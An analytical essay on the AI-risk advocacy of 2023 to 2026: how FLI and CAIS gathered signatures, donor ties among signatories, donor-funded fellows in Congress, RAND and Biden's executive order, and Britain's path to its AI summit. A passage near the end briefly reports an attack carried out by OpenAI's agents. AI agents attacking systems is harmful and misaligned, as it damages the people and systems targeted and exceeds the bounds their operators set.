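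In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories. FLI spent a total of $22,410 in the year before the letter.

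## How the signatures were gathered and why people signed

FLI could afford its 2015 letter because asking people to sign something costs very little. In 2023 FLI and CAIS again recruited well-known people by writing to them. People disagree about whether these approaches changed what recipients thought or only collected opinions they already had. The best evidence is what the organizers wrote and what people who signed or refused said afterwards.

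### Recruiting for the pause letter

According to Struckman and Kupiec, FLI first approached top researchers and people in the industry personally to sign the pause letter, and it had hundreds of their signatures weeks before publication. It then opened the letter to anybody who filled in a form on its website. Signatories also recruited one another, though not always successfully. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell 2023), an article on the Canadian business site The Logic, reported that Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of AI, said he had refused Bengio's request to sign.

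"Weeks before" is hard to reconcile with the dates. The letter names GPT-4, which OpenAI released only eight days before the date on the letter, so anyone who signed weeks earlier could not have been reacting to GPT-4. Reporters did not cover the letter widely until about 29 March, so FLI probably collected most of the early names in the two weeks after GPT-4 came out. To do that, it must have had a long list of people to write to, and those people can't have needed much persuading.

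The open form let people add false signatures, and they did so at once. Before FLI lifted its press embargo, Altman and Bill Gates topped the list, although neither had signed. Altman would have been asking his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that FLI had removed both names and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and somebody added the rapper Ja Rule. Xi Jinping and LeCun were also listed, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, and LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter. On LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about AI, commenters on *FLI open letter* noticed that whoever signed for Xi had misspelled "People's". One suggested that checking emails would delay the famous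 names by two days at most and keep readers' trust.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then stopped displaying new signatures while its staff caught up, but kept collecting them. It said it had directly verified the names near the top. A Reuters reporter separately confirmed that Musk and Mostaque had signed. FLI now describes a fuller procedure on its website, with an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has announced the signature publicly.

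Several people in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. That was too harsh on the names at the top, but reasonable for the rest. The organizers seem to have had little experience with publicity, since a practiced firm would hardly have let strangers add Altman's name twice.

The totals differ for a related reason. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March. Struckman and Kupiec, writing in May, gave over 50,000. At the end of that month CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 31,000, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still listed only 31,810. The likeliest explanation is that 50,000 people had filled in the form and about 31,000 had passed the checks. If so, FLI rejected or never processed nearly four in ten. The list has grown by at most about 800 names since May 2023, so almost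 everyone on it signed in the first ten weeks. Anybody could sign, so the total reflects the letter's publicity and is weak evidence of what experts thought.

### What the signers told two MIT students

Struckman and Kupiec studied the experts whom FLI had approached first. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Of the 37 who replied, 21 spoke to them and the others filled in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

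The paper was not peer reviewed, and the students admit to "unabashed sampling bias". They contacted only people who had signed, and those with strong feelings about the letter were probably more likely to answer. They also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which protects against misquotation but may have softened some remarks. The paper leaves out the experts who objected to the letter, including four who complained to Reuters and whose work FLI had cited in it.

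Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Many also disagreed with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that people usually weighed up the document and signed if its overall sentiment was close enough to their own. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the Senate that May that he had taken the letter "spiritually not literally", according to CIO Dive.

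The students wrote that "a large majority" of signers did not foresee an apocalypse, but they gave no count and took the wording of the finding from one anonymous respondent. The finding fits the interviews they quote, in which signers talked mostly about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, the power of a few companies and engineers who release products they don't understand. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not simply build it and let the public try it. Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us". A few signers worried about extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems.

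These signatories only half agreed with the letter, but they signed it because FLI's publicity could draw attention to their own worries. FLI used their reputations in return. Some had the companies in mind, including Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry in British Columbia, who thought the letter gave cautious firms "some cover". Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators. Others wanted to reach the public, and Baeza-Yates had noticed that the main signatories' names gave the letter a chance of doing so.

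These answers are evidence against the strong form of the campaign explanation, in which the organizers talked experts into fearing extinction, because most of these people did not fear it even after signing. The answers do support the narrower charge that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected signatures from people with a mixture of complaints about jobs, fraud and corporate power, and published them under a letter whose last question is about losing control of civilization. Newspaper readers could easily have concluded that a thousand experts shared that fear. FLI did warn that its FAQ might not reflect the signatories' views, but it gave no such warning about the letter, and people who sign a letter normally accept its contents.

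Independent updating also looks weaker as an explanation, at least if it means that GPT-4 convinced these people that AI might end the human race. Several had long been worried about something else. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist in Colorado, had been concerned "for years" about hype and a lack of attention to possible harm. Perilli had changed his mind recently, but about employment. He had worked on one of the world's biggest automation projects without ever feeling that technology seriously threatened jobs, and now the threat felt "so tangible and so real". The signers agreed that companies were moving too fast, a natural reaction to the months after ChatGPT, when Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today".

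It is unclear how many of the signatories would have spoken up without an invitation. The students' longer form included a question about when and how people first heard of the letter, but their paper does not report the answers.

### Collecting names for the extinction statement

The idea for the extinction statement seems to have come from a researcher rather than a donor. David Krueger, Bengio's former student and in 2023 an assistant professor at Cambridge, later told Canadian members of Parliament that he "initiated" it. He testified that he had been worried since 2012, that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. His dates may not be exact, since he also placed ChatGPT's November 2022 release in 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it wrote the statement. Both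 accounts could be right, if Krueger proposed the statement and CAIS settled the wording and did the work.

Roose reports that the Center for AI Safety showed its statement to several high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that the text then reached several of the big AI labs, where some employees signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The list had grown to more than 500 names by the time TIME published *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the center's director.

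FLI also helped recruit signatories. Aguirre told Brownell that it had written to some people in its network because it shared CAIS's goal. In late May Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, received an email from Tegmark with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark attached the statement and wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Brena declined. He had signed the first letter because of job losses and companies taking people's data, and he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative after the deaths and restrictions of COVID-19.

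This email is the clearest evidence of planned outreach for either text. It shows that two nonprofits, which outsiders might have thought were independent voices, were recruiting for the same document. It also shows that some people knew who had signed before they decided, which matters for the cascade explanation. Tegmark put the names in the subject line, so he evidently expected them to work better than an argument. But Brena saw the names and declined because he did not hold the belief. His is only one case, but it suggests that famous names could get people who were already worried to sign more easily than they could persuade people who were not.

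The organizers also chose whom to ask. They did not invite Sutton to sign the second text, and he assumed this was because everyone knew his position. Petition organizers normally write to likely supporters, and there is nothing improper about that, but it makes the number of signatures weak evidence of the proportion of experts who agreed. If CAIS and FLI asked 400 people and 350 signed, the statement was close to a consensus among those asked. If they asked 10,000, it was the view of a small minority. Neither organization seems to have said how many people it approached or how many refused, and that information would help settle the argument more than most of what people have written about the donors.

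### What CAIS said it was trying to do

Sutton called the statements "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way to change the Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. He meant this as an accusation, but CAIS described its own aim the same way. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on LessWrong on the day of publication, CAIS said it hoped to bring extinction risk from AI "further into the overton window".

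A statement can move the Overton window without changing what anyone believes. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", so by his account the list corrected a mistake about other people's opinions. Krueger's story of a taboo supports him, though both men had an interest in saying that many colleagues secretly agreed with them. Years later, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that the statement was intended "to establish a consensus about risks from AI". "Establish" can mean either to demonstrate or to bring about. Surveys of AI researchers give little evidence that a consensus already existed to be demonstrated, since the typical researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction at 5%. That may be enough to justify the statement, but "consensus" suggests a more settled opinion than the surveys found.

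### Why one sentence gathered more names

Hendrycks kept the statement short partly to avoid a list of thirty remedies. He also told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

Each proposal added to a statement gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose an organizer writes to 1,000 sympathetic people, each with a 90% chance of accepting any given proposal, independently of the others. About 900 would accept a statement with one proposal, but only about 42 would accept every part of a statement with thirty, because 0.9 to the 30th power is about 4.2%. The MIT interviews show that this exaggerates the effect, because people like Vardi will sign a document they mostly disagree with. Company executives, whose lawyers may read the text, are probably less willing than professors to do that.

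Altman, for example, had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The extinction statement had no more nuance, as Meyer points out, but it didn't call for a pause, and Altman signed it. Meyer concludes that the lack of detail was a big draw for executives, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options. This is plausible even if the executives were sincere, since one who feared extinction would also rather sign something that didn't restrict his company.

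The statement was short enough that people from outside the industry could sign it too. Meyer asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben why he would risk drawing attention away from his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. He was reasoning by analogy and had no particular view of the technology, but the one-sentence statement didn't require one.

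The short text also hid differences between the signers. Barto and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola signed both documents, and both had talked to Struckman and Kupiec in the weeks before CAIS published the second one. Isola was most worried that countries would use AI as a weapon, and he had mentioned regulating advanced systems as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Barto had talked about propaganda and about machines that pursue the goal they were given instead of the one people wanted. Either man could sign a sentence that ranks AI with nuclear war without contradicting anything he had said. In these two cases, the interviews suggest that CAIS recorded concerns the men already had.

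Critics complained that the sentence still pulled attention towards the distant future. The linguist Emily Bender wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the real harms that companies were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'", and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. CAIS responded in its newsletter within days of publication, listing misinformation and bias among the risks that needed attention and backing some proposals from people who work on present harms, including legal liability for developers. CAIS had left remedies out of the statement to get signatures, so the signatories had not agreed to any of these proposals.

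### Ten signatories

If the network had created the alarm, prominent signatories would probably have had ties to it and no record of worrying before those ties began. The table covers the first ten names on the Center for AI Safety's list. The second column covers public warnings about advanced AI before the release of ChatGPT. It leaves out signatures on FLI's 2015 letter, because FLI did not mention extinction in it and many people signed it without being alarmed. The third column covers jobs with the donors and nonprofits described earlier, and money from them, including investments.

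| Signatory | Public warning before November 2022 | Job with, or money from, the network |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Told the New Yorker in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones | None found |
| Yoshua Bengio | None found | Open Philanthropy grant for research at his institute, 2017 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | None found | Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind |
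| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Blog post in 2015 calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, 2017 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents caused by AI, though not on extinction | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021; an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board |
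| Dawn Song, Berkeley | None found | Open Philanthropy grant for her research on adversarial robustness; she also co-supervised Hendrycks's doctorate |
| Ted Lieu, US congressman | None found | None found |
| Bill Gates | Said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence | None found |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | None found | None found |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Compared powerful AI's likely treatment of people to people's treatment of animals, in a 2019 documentary | Same gift to OpenAI as for Altman |

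Six of the ten had a tie to the donors, which is a lot, and critics can fairly point to it. But the dates don't fit the idea that money produced the opinions well. Altman published his warning two years before the gift to OpenAI, and about ten months before OpenAI existed. Hinton and Gates had voiced concern by 2015, and nothing in the table ties them to the donors. Bengio's tie came before his alarm, but nearly six years and the release of GPT-4 separated the two. Song fits the idea best, since her grant came first and no earlier warning has turned up, but a grant for making AI systems harder to fool is an unlikely way to buy an opinion about extinction. Lieu and Zhang had no tie and no known earlier warning. The new models or the other signatories may have persuaded them, but the table doesn't show which.

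A person with no recorded tie may still have had one. Open Philanthropy often pays a university rather than the professor, grant databases miss consulting fees and travel, and friendships leave no public record. The column on warnings may also be incomplete, since people say things in lectures that nobody transcribes. A tie does not prove influence either, because a donor who wants safety research done will give to people who already care about safety.

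The ten are also the most famous people on the list and are not representative of the other several hundred. A longer copy of the list from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes, further down, people from the network itself. Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI signed, as did Hendrycks, employees of other groups that the same donors support, and the donors Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. CAIS lists Moskovitz as the head of the software company Asana and Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype. These descriptions are true but omit that Moskovitz was the main source of the money Open Philanthropy had given CAIS, and that Tallinn was the main donor to the fund that began supporting CAIS that year. CAIS could have left out the three donors without shortening the list much, and it could have avoided much suspicion by identifying them as donors.

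## Funded fellows and think tanks in Washington

Ted Lieu, the only elected official among those ten signatories, had no known tie to the donors, but the donors paid the salaries of advisers in other members' offices. Bordelon (2023) reported this in Politico on 13 October, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and many later accounts of effective altruism's power in Washington rely on his reporting. He documented salaries, job placements and an email. He also quoted critics who believed the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to extinction and away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Whether the critics were right depends on what officials would have said about AI without these advisers, and on whether officials began talking about extinction before or after the public statements.

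### How Horizon places its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until they and a host choose each other. Horizon then pays for one or two years of full-time work, at $105,000 a year for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. Zwetsloot said that the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

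Bordelon traced the legal basis to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which by his account lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the executive branch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who later investigated these arrangements, described the Act only as a program for federal agencies. If Cruz is right, fellows in senators' offices may be there under Congress's own rules. Such loans of staff are common. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz noted that the foundation had asked for money to support 1,630 people under the Act. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, so they are hard to count.

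By October 2023, current and former Horizon fellows were working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Bordelon found them in the congressional offices listed below and asked each office for a response.

| Office | Fellow | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich, Democrat | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds, Republican | AI | None |
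| Sen. Todd Young, Republican | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI; came straight from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; later hired full-time | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chipmaking and research |

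Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had picked to help him write AI legislation. Any office would give replies like these, but Young's has some outside support. Three months earlier, Axios (2023) had named the two people leading his AI work, and both were regular aides. Blumenthal's reply is the least reassuring, because his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with his plan to license AI companies, an idea the head of OpenAI had also proposed. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among the things the fellows would do.

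Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-run effects of technology. It also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's web page no longer includes the passage about shared interests.

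The document shows that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its interests, but not that it required fellows to share them. A program can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening for their views, if it recruits where such people look for jobs. The effective altruism movement's website carries a notice for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Horizon also advertises elsewhere, including on a Rutgers University job board, where applications were open until the end of August 2026. Some fellows don't share the funder's fears. The Washington Examiner's critical article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* acknowledges that some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI.

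Horizon's claim to financial independence is weaker. Zwetsloot said Horizon turns away donors who want specific policy outcomes and that Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of the budget still came from Open Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

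Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, thinks that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests, which is a sensible rule whatever the fellows believe. But he went further than the evidence when he said that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, a description that fits another group of fellows much better. The fellows he was describing were funded by a philanthropist who had invested in one AI company.

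### Fellows with other paymasters

Bordelon (December 2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to an excerpt on the forum belfry.rip, the six-member "rapid response cohort" had substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Hundreds of other outside-funded fellows were working across the government, many with links to the tech industry.

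So by late 2023 donors who feared AI and companies that sold it were both paying for AI advisers in Congress. If advisers' opinions followed their funding, the two groups of advisers should have disagreed, at least on rules that the companies disliked. The donors' fellows were cheap by Washington standards. A dozen of them at Horizon's usual salary would cost about $1.3 million a year, whereas five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, though only part of that lobbying was about AI.

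Supporters and critics of the network agreed that it had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Travis Moore, a former House aide, had started a similar program, TechCongress, a decade earlier because he could not find experts when he needed them. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has since placed 140 people. The shortage gives senators an innocent reason to accept free advisers. It also gives those advisers more influence than their small number suggests, because when only one person in an office understands the models, colleagues cannot easily tell what that person has left out.

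### Alstott's licensing proposal

An email of 19 April 2023 is the best evidence that the network was lobbying Congress before the extinction statement. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, wrote to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay's founder set up. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to "constrain the proliferation" of the most capable systems. He said he had shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

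RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said that Alstott had wanted to keep the plan private because it was not final. That same month, Open Philanthropy had given RAND a grant for work on AI risk. Hiday said that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence RAND's recommendations.

Alstott sent the email four weeks after the pause letter and almost six weeks before CAIS published its sentence. Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for licenses 27 days after the email, so some staff had probably already read a detailed version of the idea. The outreach was planned, and the request for secrecy may make it look worse than it was. The figure of 40 is Alstott's own, and people who circulate a draft have reason to exaggerate how many others have seen it. Bordelon did not identify the staff or show what they did with the plan. Someone evidently gave the email to a reporter,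 so not everyone who saw it was an ally.

Alstott was also circulating a plan to license advanced AI, which would have been of little use to a congressional aide who did not already think the technology dangerous. Later that year, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included licensing in their legislative framework. Alstott may have influenced them, but Altman had already proposed licensing in public, at a hearing that Blumenthal chaired. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

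### RAND and the executive order

The network's clearest effect on policy was on the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order required companies building the most powerful models to report to the government on their work and safety tests, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. In December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write the order. Cruz summarized the findings in a letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. By this account, Alstott and others gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contained the reporting rules.

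RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But the Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an important executive action he expected the following week. These statements could all be true if his staff did the work. No one seriously disputes that RAND took part, but there is disagreement about how much of the text it supplied.

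Cruz added that all six recommendations Alstott gave a Senate panel on 19 September appeared in the order. This is weaker evidence than the drafts, because Alstott was probably already discussing the order with the White House and may have recommended what he knew was coming. He and Matheny had worked in the Biden White House, and officials who wanted technical help would naturally have called former colleagues, even without a grant from Open Philanthropy. The order also did not include the licenses in Alstott's April plan. Cruz mainly complained that the order would let the government police misinformation, which had never been the donors' chief concern.

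Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting where RAND employees voiced concerns. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas. Bordelon said he understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its grants beyond the area it wanted people to study. He added that even critics thought most of those involved were "true believers". But choosing the area is a form of influence, because a think tank with a large grant to study catastrophic risk will write more about catastrophic risk, even if each of its papers is honest.

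Bordelon also described a "chilling effect", in which experts who doubted the emphasis on extinction would not say so on the record because the same donors might fund them. His longer article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes several researchers who asked for anonymity for this reason. One called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". This fear is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record. Some academics, such as Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, did criticize the network by name.

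Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, made the most specific accusation when she said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophes to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that funding work on catastrophes did not mean dismissing other research. He pointed out that people had derided its pandemic grants as speculative before COVID-19. His comparison fairly answers those who think the subject silly, but not the complaint that one donor had become too important to offend.

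### What lawmakers said, and when

The record is too small to test properly whether the fellows changed minds in Congress, but it doesn't show that the members who hosted them were the most alarmed. The most frightened senators that autumn were Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan, and Bordelon reported no Horizon fellow in either's office. Both senators spoke at the September hearing where Alstott testified. Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", so he was apparently frightened already.

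Rounds had two AI advisers with funding from Open Philanthropy and AI companies. In December he said that the thought of AI-made biological weapons, a common worry among effective altruists, kept him awake, but that he would not significantly slow American firms while China raced ahead. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow too. In October Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on one of its subcommittees, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about such risks but more concerned about AI that was already sorting résumés.

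After a forum in October, Schumer told reporters that some people in the room were worried and others were not, and that "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". By December he was asking the guests at another forum for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI wipes out humanity, according to The Daily Beast. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had put hers at 15% the month before. The article treats Schumer's question as a sign of effective altruist influence, and the term did come from those circles. But a skeptical senator would ask the same question, because a number is easier to challenge than a vague warning.

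Lieu had signed the extinction statement in May, but in November he expressed doubts about much of the case behind it. FLI was one of the groups that had recruited signatories. At a Capitol Hill screening that month of an FLI film about AI and nuclear war, FLI's Emilia Javorsky urged him to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download. He would not commit himself. Minutes later he told Bordelon that he wasn't sure AI posed threats on the scale that FLI described. He thought the people who warned of them were sincere, but wondered why they so seldom asked him to deal with biased facial recognition.

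Nearly all these remarks date from September 2023 or later. By then the lawmakers had seen months of headlines about the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, and many had met the companies' chief executives. Fellows may have reinforced the message, but they were one influence among many. Politico's reporting mainly covers how Washington responded to the alarm and contains little about how CAIS and FLI obtained their signatures, so it can't explain why Hinton or Bengio spoke out in the spring.

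People from the network were working in the White House before 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while serving there between March 2021 and June 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Georgetown paid his salary under the 1970 Act, and the government reimbursed it every month. He said that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

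The article acknowledges that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's views. The episode is still good evidence that people in the network could shape policy. But the policy they shaped concerned competition with China, and no surge in public warnings about extinction followed in 2021 or 2022.

### What followed in Congress

The Politico stories first led to suspicion of RAND. In December 2023, House lawmakers wrote to NIST, which was considering RAND for an AI safety research grant. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that the lawmakers told the agency to put scientific merit and transparency first. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process.

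In July 2024 Cruz asked four agencies for information about their outside-funded AI staff. He reasoned that the government had completed more than a hundred tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, so somebody else must have done the work. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". Cruz was confusing the donors with the industry. In his September letter to Matheny, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". In November, according to FedScoop, he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent.

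By then the companies had largely won the argument in Congress. Politico reported in 2024 that a loose alliance of IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch had persuaded important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems, now said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, called licensing "the wrong path". Young, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

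This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had taken over Washington. Within about a year, the same news outlet reported first that effective altruists dominated the debate and then that their opponents had overtaken them, while Horizon kept placing fellows. Influence that fades so quickly looks more like ordinary lobbying, which becomes less effective when someone with more money arrives.

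Scrutiny of Horizon resumed in 2025, after Republicans took control of the government. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the program partisan. The paper focused on Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its hosts direct the fellows' work. Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, since national security hawks had their own reasons to keep chips from China.

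The models themselves were an obvious reason that lawmakers became more alarmed again in 2026. Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked at a House roundtable in April whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the attack as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. Obernolte introduced a bill on frontier AI the same day.

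According to the Stanford Review, Anthropic was among the largest contributors to both men's campaigns. The donations may have helped win their attention, but the attack explains the timing of Lieu's bill much better, and it provided the example of concrete harm he had asked for in 2024. Lawmakers' own investments gave them a reason to go slowly. At least 105 members of Congress reported household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. In September 2026, Congress adjourned until after the midterm elections without passing a law to regulate AI.

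## Advisers and think tanks in London

The British government changed course faster than Congress did. Its March 2023 policy white paper treated human extinction as a remote possibility. Ten weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and by September his officials were working with CAIS. Some reporters and researchers attributed the change to advisers with ties to effective altruism. Others gave more weight to the AI companies, news coverage or Sunak's own ambitions.

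### From the white paper to the summit

In its white paper of 29 March, the UK government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply broad principles such as fairness and transparency without any new law at first. It cited a review in which Sir Patrick Vallance, its former chief scientific adviser, had warned that regulating too early could stifle innovation. A central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI. Officials therefore already knew the argument about existential risk but saw no urgency. They must have written the white paper without taking the pause letter into account, because the letter was only just reaching the newspapers when the paper came out.

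Two weeks later, on 13 April, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. It begins with a dinner at a London researcher's home that February. Hogarth warned that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, 2023) and urged companies to cooperate, spend more on safety and accept some government oversight. A reader commented on LessWrong's *Financial Times We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) that the essay had apparently been the most read story on the newspaper's website. That month the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.

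On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". CAIS published the extinction statement six days later, so its publication can't have put the subject on Sunak's agenda. The pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation all came before the meeting.

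TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) complicates this order of events. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak had asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They may have misremembered when he asked. Sunak could also have seen the extinction statement before publication, since Tegmark was already using Amodei's name to recruit signatories in late May. If so, someone took the text to him, which would be good evidence for the campaign explanation.

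Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a trip to Washington to see President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned that dozens of experts had warned the previous week that AI might endanger humanity. It also cited talks with the company chiefs and the G7 countries, and claimed that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster.

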